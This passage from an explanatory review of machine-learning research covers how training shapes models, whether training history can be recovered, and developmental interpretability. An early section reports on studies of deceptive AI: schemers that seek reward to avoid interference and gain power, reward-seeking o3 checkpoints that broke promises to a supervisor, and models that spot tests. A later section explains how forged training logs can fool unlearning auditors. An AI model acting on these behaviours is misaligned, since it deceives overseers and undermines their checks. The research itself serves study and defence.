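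Other evidence is more mixed. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested six models on grammar with common and very rare words. On a test of which verbs can drop an argument, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 87.0% to 72.6% as the words became rarer, but under another scoring method it fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. On a test of plural agreement, the yes-or-no score didn't fall. So the training objective can help researchers decide where to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't reliably predict how large they will be or whether a given test will reveal them.

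The way a model was trained also doesn't predict which answers it will fall back on. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) asked three small models which shift had produced various strings of letters. The strings were random, so every shift was equally likely. All three models favoured some shifts over others, but their preferences differed.

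Almost any neural network does worse on tasks that are rare in its training data, whatever its objective. Doing worse when the correct answer is improbable is more specific to systems that learn to predict text, so it is better evidence that the objective matters. To establish which part of training caused either effect, researchers would have to change the training and compare the results.

### Several motives, one set of rewards

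Developers especially want to know what a model is aiming for when it does what they reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the model that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to high rewards. Some patterns act as motives, meaning they favour whatever actions the model expects to lead to a certain result. Mallen and Shlegeris use motives to predict behaviour and don't claim that any part of the network corresponds to one.

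In their simplified picture of training, three kinds of motive could earn the highest possible reward:

- **Fitness-seekers** aim for reward itself, or for something closely tied to selection, such as influence over the model's behaviour after deployment.
- **Schemers** have some other long-term goal, and seek reward because it helps them survive training and gain power later.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives, such as passing the test cases in coding tasks and flattering users in conversation, that together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

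The motive developers intended may not earn the highest reward. If a faulty test sometimes rewards incorrect code, a model that tries to write correct code will earn less reward than one that tries to pass the test.

Predicting which of several equally rewarded motives a model will learn requires other considerations, and these conflict. A general motive such as seeking reward may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of special cases. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which makes training more likely to produce one of them. But a schemer has to work out each time why reward serves its goal, and training may favour quicker ways of thinking. Pretraining also matters, because current models finish reinforcement learning without ever trying many of the tricks that would have earned them more reward.

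One reader objected that counting the possible schemers proves nothing without an account of which solutions networks tend to learn. This seems right, because most settings of a network's weights are useless, yet training reliably produces useful ones. Mallen and Shlegeris also accept that the order of events could matter. A model that loses reward for a trick early on may never try a subtler version that would have worked. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models' own reflection, which the selection model leaves out, might be the main influence on their motives. The selection model is therefore more useful for listing candidate motives than for choosing among them.

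### Telling the motives apart

These motives lead to the same behaviour in training, so telling them apart requires a situation where they would lead to different behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive.

| Motive | In training | On an honest test | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
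| Reward | Best-scoring behaviour | Takes the reward | Probably does whatever seems likely to score well |
| Influence after deployment | Best-scoring behaviour | Refuses, to avoid losing its influence | Tries to look desirable enough to stay in use |
| A long-term goal (scheming) | Best-scoring behaviour | Probably refuses, so that developers will deploy it | Seeks power |
| A kludge of narrow motives | Best-scoring behaviour | Depends on the motives | Depends on the motives |

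A model that takes the offer is probably a reward-seeker, but one that refuses could be a schemer or the model its developers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking by changing models' beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an OpenAI grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that insists on honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

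The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Over the run, the model's honesty came to depend much more on which kind of grader the documents described.

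The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and another authority's. In earlier trials that described only one authority's preferences, models assumed that the others would agree. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style, and adopted it because it reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law. When the documents described two authorities with conflicting preferences, the method usually identified which one a model had learned to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

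This is strong evidence that the late checkpoint sought reward more than the early one did, at least on tasks like these. Højmark and colleagues point out that it doesn't show why the model sought reward. A reward-seeker, which seeks reward for its own sake, and a schemer, which seeks it to avoid interference, will respond the same way to information about what the grader rewards.

Researchers could tell those two apart by behaviour only if approval no longer helped the model with anything else and the model believed this. A competent schemer would have good reason to suspect that such a situation was a test. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised simpler tests. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

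Mallen and Shlegeris think it would be harder for a model to disguise its internal computations than its actions, although methods for reading those computations may be unreliable. Researchers already have some evidence from a model's internals about reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. To identify a schemer, researchers would need similar evidence about a longer-term goal, for example that the model stops working for reward when they suppress its representation of that goal.

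## Can the training history be recovered from the finished model?

A complete training history determines the final weights, but different histories can end with the same weights. In the model with two weights, training from a given start ends in the same place whatever order the examples come in, so nobody could work out the order from the final weights. People still have practical reasons to investigate a model's training history. Someone who asked a company to delete her records may want to know whether its model still depends on them. A laboratory may suspect that a competitor's chatbot is a copy of its own model, and a firm that downloads a model may want to know what the previous owner trained it on.

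### Two batches with the same update

European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, which has led to research on "machine unlearning" for neural networks. A company can retrain its model without the person's data, which is expensive, or adjust the weights to approximate what retraining would have produced. Many adjustment methods are judged successful if the new weights are close to those of a model that never used the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that this standard is faulty, because a model that did train on the data may meet it without any adjustment.

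Their argument depends on the fact that each training step averages over a batch of examples. Take a model with a single weight w that learns to estimate the average of some numbers, with a loss of (w − x)²/2 on each number x. One step changes the weight to

w − η × (w − average of the batch)

Suppose w starts at 0 and η is 0.1. A batch containing 2 and 8 has an average of 5, so it moves w to 0.5. A batch containing 4 and 6 has the same average, so it also moves w to 0.5. If the person who supplied the 8 asks the company to remove it, the company can claim that the batch contained 4 and 6, and the weights before and after the step will be consistent with that claim.

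A company can forge an entire training log to hide that it trained on a particular example. The log lists the checkpoint and the batch at every step, and an auditor checks it by rerunning the steps. For each batch that contains the example, the company draws many other batches from the rest of its data and computes the update each would have produced from the same checkpoint. In the log, it then replaces the original batch with the one whose update is closest to the original update. The checkpoints and the final model stay the same.

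Matching one number is easy, but a real network has thousands or billions of weights, and the forged batch has to give nearly the right update for all of them. Large batches make this easier, because their averages vary less. If the updates from single examples have a total variance of σ² around their mean, the chance that the average over b examples is more than ε from that mean is at most

σ² / (b ε²)

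With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and batches of 10,000, the chance that a batch's average is more than 0.1 from the mean is at most 1%. Two batches drawn separately therefore have at least a 98% chance of both averaging within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other.

Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, however small an error the auditor allows, some datasets can be forged using another dataset with no examples in common. The proof assumes that the forger can choose the batch size and keep collecting data indefinitely. So an auditor cannot, in general, use the weights or the log to prove that an example was absent. In an experiment on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, forged batches of 1,000 images reproduced the original updates with an error of about 10⁻⁶. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the forger could use only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

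### Whether a forgery would pass

An auditor who reruns an honest training step usually gets slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and a graphics chip may add them in a different order each time. A forgery will therefore pass if its error is small enough to look like rounding. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of error. For a digit-reading network, honest reruns differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same model of chip and 10⁻⁷ on another. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times in the least precise one.

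Replacing one example in a large batch is easier because the others stay the same, but the error still ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. It was largest for examples that the model predicted badly, because these change the weights most and are hard to imitate. The forger also has to succeed every time the example appears, typically once in each pass through the data.

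Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) had found a similar pattern in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*. They tested whether a company could use forged logs to deny a correct result from a membership inference test, which estimates whether a given example was in a model's training data. Under the tolerance they used, the company could do so for at least 98.8% of the examples in one image dataset and 87.8% in another, but not for outliers. A stricter auditor would probably reject many of these logs. But both studies suggest that a model's dependence on an unusual example is harder to explain away than its dependence on a typical one.

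How strict an auditor can be depends on the equipment. Baluta and colleagues have argued that auditors should accept no error at all, and Suliman's team did get exactly zero error when it used the same chip and software and switched off the setting that varies the order of addition. On a different chip, with that setting still off, the error for an honest log reached 10⁻⁶, so an auditor who allowed at most 10⁻⁸ would have rejected it.

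There is also a theoretical reply. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible data could imitate a given update to within ε. Under some assumptions about the smoothness of the loss, the volume is at most proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the update. With d = 12 and r = 2, halving the tolerance makes this limit 32 times smaller. Random draws from ordinary data would almost never produce a very close forgery, so a forger would need peculiar data, which an auditor could in principle notice. But a forger can search for suitable data instead of waiting for a lucky draw. Suliman and colleagues suspect that the search for an exact match is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they haven't proved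 it.

These replies make forging a much less promising way to deceive an auditor who has every checkpoint. They don't help someone with only the final weights, who has no steps to rerun. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only that it followed a suitable procedure, and they recommend computations that outsiders can verify. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs of this kind, with defences against two known ways of forging batches. The company has to supply these proofs, since nobody can extract them from the weights later.

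A forged training log shows only that the model could have had a different history, and some possible histories are far less likely than others. If a model recites a long private letter word for word, the letter was almost certainly in its training data, even if someone could forge a log that omits it. Statistical evidence can therefore support conclusions about a model's training history that can't be strictly proved.

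### Testing descent by training order

Language models memorise text from late in training better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether one model descends from another. Suppose a laboratory suspects that a company built its chatbot by fine-tuning the laboratory's model. The laboratory shuffled its texts at random before training and knows the order in which they were used. If the chatbot descends from the laboratory's model, it should give slightly higher probabilities to the later texts. Otherwise, its predictions can't depend on the order, because the order was random.

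The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is statistically independent of the laboratory's training run. The test statistic is the rank correlation, across many training texts xᵢ, between

log(P(xᵢ) / P₀(xᵢ)) and tᵢ

where P is the probability that the suspect model gives the text, P₀ is the probability from a reference model known to be independent of the run, and tᵢ is the step at which the run used the text. Dividing by P₀ allows for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others.

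Here is the calculation with only five texts:

| Position in the training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of P/P₀ (5 is the highest) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.8. If the suspect model is independent, all 120 orders of the texts were equally likely, and eight of them would have given a correlation at least this high. The p-value is 8/120, or about 0.07. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the texts are about or what else the suspect model trained on, because all the randomness comes from the laboratory's shuffle.

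With real models the correlation is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the laboratory can test many texts. A correlation of 0.01 would be weak evidence with 10,000 texts, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about 16% of the time. With a million texts, that probability would be less than one in 10²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models that other people had derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose training data are public. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the 29 models derived from Pythia. The other four were all of the smallest size tested, and in the three with the highest p-values, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. For the 12 models derived from OLMo, the p-value was always below 10⁻⁴ and usually below 10⁻¹³.

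The test also exposed an error in the records of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study how training unfolds. Its documentation says it trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its predictions showed no correlation with the order of that dataset (p = 0.91). They did correlate with the order of the original dataset (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), so the model's label is almost certainly wrong.

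Traces of the order of the training data can survive a great deal of further training. One OLMo model trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the order of that first pass was still detectable (p < 10⁻¹⁰). Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing shows through later writing.

A simpler method treats similar writing as evidence that one model was copied from another, but it can wrongly link models that were trained separately. On one published measure of similarity, Pythia-1.4b scored 0.771 with a model fine-tuned from it and 0.798 with a model from a separate training run on nearly the same data. A test based on this measure would have classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. Two models may behave similarly only because they learned from similar data. Evidence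 that they share a training run has to come from something peculiar to that run, such as a random shuffle.

The order test needs the laboratory's training record and, from the suspect model, only its outputs. Token probabilities work best, but sampled answers can be used instead. If the laboratory has only text that the suspect model wrote, it can look for phrases that match particular stages of its own training data, but this takes several hundred thousand tokens. It can also repeat the last part of its own model's training with the data reshuffled and check which version predicts the text best. With very small models, this second method worked on as few as 320 tokens, but it stopped working once the suspect model had trained on extra data equal to about 1% of the original run.

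An outsider should also check that the laboratory published the order of its texts, or otherwise committed to it, before the suspect model existed. Otherwise the laboratory could forge this record too, by sorting the texts according to the probabilities that the suspect model gives them, and the correlation would be perfect.

### The subject of a narrow fine-tune

The firm that downloaded a model has no training record to test against, but it may have the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the public model it came from. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting one model's activations from the other's can reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even when the models are run on unrelated text.

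They ran both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and, for each of the first five tokens, computed

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

at a layer in the middle of the network. They then interpreted δ in two ways. One was to insert it into a prompt that makes the model name the tokens it corresponds to. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the top token was "Culinary". The other was to steer the fine-tuned model with a larger multiple of δ. When they asked a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer recommended high-growth stocks.

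To measure how informative the activation results were, they gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. Researchers had fine-tuned these models narrowly for experiments. With the results and five questions to each model, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got most of the details right in only 30% of cases, and the second in 1%. One model had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted entirely of numbers, and the first agent worked this out without asking any questions.

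The likely reason is overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by favouring cakes in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three models and improved predictions of ordinary text in two, as expected if the bias towards cakes hurt predictions on other text.

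A developer can easily weaken the trace, deliberately or not. Adding ordinary text equal to a tenth of the fine-tuning data weakened it considerably. When there was as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, the agents no longer reliably identified even the general subject. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, left little or no readable trace. The method therefore works best on the narrowly trained models that researchers build for experiments, so those models may be poor stand-ins for others. The reward behind the goblins was one of many in a varied training run, and a reward like that might leave nothing this method could detect.

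### Different pasts behind similar scores

In these studies, researchers found traces of earlier training in a model's outputs or activations. A harder case is a pair of models that have come to behave the same way. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, starting both networks in a pair from the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

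In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other and both at least 97%. Mutlu then measured how much their representations differed by averaging a standard similarity measure over two layers and subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0 means the two networks represent the images in the same way. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates on the shared data, so the difference showed no sign of shrinking.

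New classifiers trained on either network's representations did almost equally well when they had 500 labelled examples of each digit, so the difference didn't mean that one network had learned less. The result was similar when the two tasks used upright and rotated images of all ten digits, so it didn't depend on the tasks having different digits.

After 10,000 shared updates, the networks were equally accurate but still disagreed on 2.7% of images. Each got only about 1.5% wrong, so most of their mistakes must have been different, and a close look at their outputs would have told them apart. Mutlu doesn't report a comparison between networks that learned the tasks in the same order but differed in some trivial way, such as the order of images within each task. Small differences early in training can grow, so it's unclear how much of the 0.139 comes from the order of the tasks. Showing that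 two networks differ also doesn't show which training history produced which network.

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, come closer to that. They study simple recurrent networks in which some combinations of weights affect the output and others don't. A model with two weights and the output z × m × x illustrates the idea. The weights z = 2, m = 3 and the weights z = 1, m = 6 both multiply the input by 6, so no input can distinguish them. But if g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product zm, a small training step changes the product by about

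−η g (z² + m²)

The sum in brackets is 13 for the first pair of weights and 37 for the second, so the second model learns almost three times as fast. Ger and Barak found the same effect in pairs of recurrent networks that gave identical outputs, even on noisy inputs, until training resumed. Further training can therefore reveal differences between models that no amount of testing without training would.

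Such hidden differences don't always record the training history. In the two-weight model, plain gradient descent with very small steps never changes m² − z². If the model starts at z = 2 and m = 3, where this quantity is 5, and is trained to multiply by 12 and then by 6 again, it returns to exactly the same weights. This is because 2 and 3 are the only positive weights for which the product is 6 and m² − z² is 5. The detour therefore can't be recovered from the final weights. Ger and Barak's linear networks also returned to their earlier weights when they learned one task, then another, then the first again. Adding noise to the training targets broke the conservation rule that had brought the weights back, as did using Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent.

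Networks with a nonlinear activation function don't follow that rule, and their earlier training can leave a trace. Ger and Barak simulated 20 of them in pairs with identical starting weights. Each network first learned either to hold a signal in memory or to add up a signal over time, and then all 20 learned to imitate the same separate network. A simple classifier could tell which task a network had learned first from the combinations of weights that don't affect the output. It could also tell from the combinations that do affect the output, but only because training had not quite finished. Adding a little noise to the measurements reduced its accuracy on those combinations to chance.

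This is the clearest case of a training history that shows in the weights but not in behaviour. The result comes from simplified equations for very simple networks, and the classifier had to learn from other networks whose histories were known. Nobody has dozens of copies of a commercial chatbot with different known histories, so it isn't clear how anyone would apply this approach to one.

### What different kinds of access allow

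| Question | What the investigator needs | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model descend from that training run? | The run's data order, fixed in advance, and many outputs from the model | Good, unless later training has badly damaged the model |
| What was the last fine-tune about? | The weights before and after it | Good for narrow fine-tuning, poor for broad training |
| Which of two known histories did this network have? | Its weights, and similar networks with known histories | Shown only in simple simulated networks |
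| Did training include this example? | The model and the example | Better for unusual examples than for typical ones |
| Did training leave this example out? | Proof of how the training was done | Impossible in general from the weights alone |

Even the successful methods need something besides the finished model, and most of them also need a candidate history to test. The order test can confirm a suspicion about a particular training run, but it can't identify an unknown one. Comparing activations comes closest to finding something nobody had guessed, but it requires a copy of the model from before the change.

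OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's goblin habit by searching its own training records. Someone with only the model's weights would have had no earlier checkpoint to subtract from them and no data order to test. They could have learned a lot about the habit without finding out that a reward for a nerdy style had encouraged it.

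## Does watching a mechanism form help to show what it does?

A laboratory that saves checkpoints during training can run the same tests on each one, see when an internal structure forms, and compare what the model could do before and after. Some researchers think this kind of evidence is necessary to determine reliably what a structure does.

### The case for studying development

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra compares researchers who examine only finished models to creationists, because they ignore how the models developed. She points out that a structure in a finished network may do a job the network still needs, or it may be a side effect of training that was never useful. It may also be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if the network needed it early in training but later stopped using it. These possibilities can look alike in the final checkpoint,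 so she recommends repeating any analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

She had to do this in her own research. When her team fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds, the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The runs might have become trapped in different regions of weight space, or one cluster might have been an earlier stage that slower runs had not yet left. Earlier checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster.

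Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, made the case again in 2026. They would be confident that a structure is linked to an ability if the link held throughout training and in different settings, but most research on mechanisms examines one model, often at one checkpoint. Even comparing a trained network with its untrained version can help. They cite studies in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Those networks have learned nothing, so an interpretation that looks as good for them as for a trained network probably reflects patterns in the input data or the researcher's expectations.

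Saphra accepts that some claims need no evidence from training, such as the claim that a neuron activates when the input has a certain property. She also accepts that claims about causes need interventions, and that watching training cannot replace them.

### Neurons that respond to one kind of image

Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as cats. Researchers measure this with

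selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and b is its average on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. It would be natural to assume that a network recognises cats by using its cat neurons. But researchers had found that they could remove many such neurons from a finished network with little effect on its accuracy, which made it puzzling that networks had them.

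Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied class-selective neurons during the training of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. In the early and middle layers, class selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, or pass through the training data, and fell over the next few. Removing the most selective neurons from these layers generally did more harm in the first epochs than later, while removing random neurons did about the same harm throughout.

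Ranadive and colleagues then added a penalty for selectivity in these layers to the training loss. Networks trained with the penalty from the start ended up much less accurate than normal ones. When the penalty began after five epochs, or even after one, the networks were almost as accurate as normal ones. The researchers concluded that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from a brief period when the network needed them.

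This is a reasonable explanation, but three results weaken the evidence that networks need selectivity early in training. Removing random neurons did more harm than removing selective ones, even in the first epochs. The penalty made little difference at a twentieth of the strength, whenever it began. Strongly encouraging selectivity in the first epochs also hurt accuracy, so any large disturbance at that stage might be harmful. Ranadive and colleagues say they don't know how early selectivity would help a network learn.

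Removing these neurons had already shown that the finished network hardly uses them, and the history then suggested why they were there. Selective neurons in the last block of layers also appeared during the first epoch, but the network continued to depend on them until the end of training, so knowing only when neurons formed would not have been enough to tell which ones still mattered.

### Attention between related words

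Saphra's own main example in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* comes from BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in one grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. It seems obvious that these heads help the model with grammar. Saphra sorts the evidence for this by how researchers obtained it and by whether it concerns finished models or how models develop during training.

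| | Finished models | Models during training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Some heads link grammatically related words | The links form abruptly, just before grammar improves |
| Correlation across models | None found in 25 models with different seeds | No evidence reported |
| Intervention | Removing these heads does more harm than removing others | Preventing the links from forming leaves grammar poor |

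The title refers to an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each mother. The markings help the bird recognise eggs that a cuckoo finch has laid in its nest, though naturalists first took them for camouflage. Some of the best evidence for this is developmental. When birds that lay such eggs spread to an island with no cuckoos, their eggs lose the markings over many generations.

The developmental evidence about BERT comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score, so guessing would average 50%. In three training runs, the links between related words appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards.

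To find out whether the links caused the improvement, they changed the training loss to

loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages the links and a negative λ encourages them. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Links encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
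| Links discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Links discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The second row makes it less likely that discouraging the links hurt grammar only by making the model worse overall, because encouraging the links damaged the model's predictions even more and left its grammar intact. Encouraging them also made the jump in grammar happen earlier. These results are good evidence that the links, or something closely tied to them, help BERT learn grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected a related structure as well.

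They go further and call the links necessary for grammatical ability, which seems too strong. Models without the links still scored well above 50%, so they had learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. But the gap widened with longer training, and after 300,000 steps the models without the links scored 62%, compared with 75% for normal models.

Besides removing the links, the penalty led models to develop a different strategy from about step 6,000, which seemed to rely on more distant words. If the researchers lifted the penalty after the model had settled into this strategy, the usual jump in links never came. If they lifted it while the strategy was still forming, the model ended up worse than if they had lifted it earlier or later. Intervening during training therefore gives the model a different history, and it may differ from the original in many ways. The poor grammar could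 come from the missing links or from the strategy that replaced them.

The experiment also can't show whether the model needs the links when it takes the grammar test or only needed them while it was learning, because the penalty stayed in place until the end of training. Ranadive and colleagues could separate these possibilities for image classifiers because they also tried a penalty that began after the selective neurons had formed.

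### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next last time, are the best-studied case. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that they provide most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. They measured this ability as

in-context learning = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

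because a model that makes good use of earlier text should find later tokens easier to predict. In models with more than one layer, this number rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at token 500 as at token 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models never developed either, as one would expect if an induction head needs an earlier head to tell it which token came before.

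The models' predictions also changed in a way that fitted the mechanism. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

All of this is correlation. Olsson and colleagues noted that models might learn at this point how to combine information from different layers, and that this could make possible both induction heads and other, more important mechanisms. So they also changed the architecture. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing vectors called keys, one for each position, and they let each head blend neighbouring keys:

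new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, which lies between 0 and 1. Since the key at each position now carries information about the token before it, a single layer can do an induction head's job. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and combining layers can't explain the jump in a model with only one layer. Deeper models with the change developed in-context learning earlier than usual.

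"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports the effect of removing induction heads from small models after training. In models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. The paper has no such results for its largest models and describes the evidence there as correlational.

Later work confirmed much of this but showed that "in-context learning" had been used for two different abilities. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model does a task after seeing several examples of it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, the source of the function vectors used in steering. Few heads were among the strongest of both kinds, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. *Function Vectors in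 Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported some of this overlap, along with heads that helped with few-shot tasks but didn't behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

The overlap had made induction heads look more important for few-shot learning than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights did about as well on few-shot tasks as when they lost random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more harm. On the measure Olsson's team had used, induction heads usually mattered more. The two teams' ablation results could both be right, because the teams had measured different things.

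### Whether one kind of head grows out of the other

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at checkpoints of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first been strong induction heads, but no function-vector heads turned into induction heads. They suggested that induction heads might help function-vector heads form, and proposed testing this by interfering with induction heads during training.

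Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did something close to this. They trained a model with a billion weights and ignored its errors on every token it could have predicted by copying, about 32% of tokens. After 5,000 steps, it could continue a repeated random sequence 13% of the time, compared with 94% for a normal model. A third model, trained with errors ignored on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, also managed 94%, so the loss of training signal didn't cause the difference.

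They then gave the models 34 few-shot tasks that call for something other than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. By the end of training, the normal model averaged 20.6% and the one with less copying averaged 19.5%. In some tasks the right answer happened to appear among the examples, which helps a model that copies. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the normal model scored 15.1% and the one with less copying scored 22.1%. The ability to do these tasks appeared at about the same point in both models, although the one with less copying never went through the sudden change that Olsson's team had described. That model still developed function-vector heads.

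The sudden jump therefore isn't necessary for few-shot learning, even though few-shot accuracy normally starts to rise at about the same time. A weaker version of the stepping-stone idea remains possible, because the altered model still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker.

Sabry and Belz (2025) ran the opposite experiment in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixing short repeated sequences into the training text to encourage induction heads. The heads became more active, but the models didn't consistently do better on few-shot tasks. When the researchers removed the strongest induction heads, performance fell by the largest proportion in models trained only on ordinary text. The repeated sequences seem to have spread the copying over more heads, so the models depended less on the strongest ones.

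The number of induction heads a model develops also depends on whether it has another way to copy. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a built-in copying component formed 4 induction heads in one test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but were better at copying. Judging these models' copying ability by their number of induction heads would rank them in the wrong order.

### What a structure does now

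Saphra's strongest objection to relying on finished models is that ablation, or removing a component, can make the component look essential even if another one cancels its effect. Suppose that a head adds 5 to the score for a word, and that later in training the model develops another component that subtracts 5. Together they leave the score unchanged, but if an experimenter removes only the head, the score drops by 5 and the model may fail. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra similarly said that if removing a neuron ruins a model's French, this may show only that the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model.

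Checkpoints might show that the head formed long before the component that cancels it, which would be a useful clue about what to test. But confirming the cancellation requires removing both parts from the finished model and checking that its output stays the same.

Models can also have the same structure but depend on it to different degrees. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined. Removing the strongest head in each model clearly reduced copying in three of them, but had a weak or undetectable effect in models from the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have compensated in those models. Nobody could have predicted which models would be affected just from knowing how induction heads usually form.

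One good way to combine the two approaches is to repeat the ablation at every checkpoint. Trott describes doing this with a colleague for ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the smallest Pythia model, two heads in one layer began to attend to the word before "lamb" at about the time the model began to separate the two meanings. Removing such heads had no effect at early checkpoints, when the model couldn't yet tell the meanings apart, but at later checkpoints it did more harm than removing random heads. This is much better evidence than timing alone that the heads help the model separate the meanings. The result was less clear in larger models, where several heads did similar work.

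### Seventy epochs or thirteen thousand

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, August 2026) examines how little observation can establish on its own. The study used a small model that answers questions about an invented world by following a chain of relations. A three-step question might ask for the neighbour of the teacher of Ann's brother. One copy trained on questions written in symbols, and another on similar questions in English-like sentences. Each had to get more than 95% of unseen questions right before moving on to longer chains.

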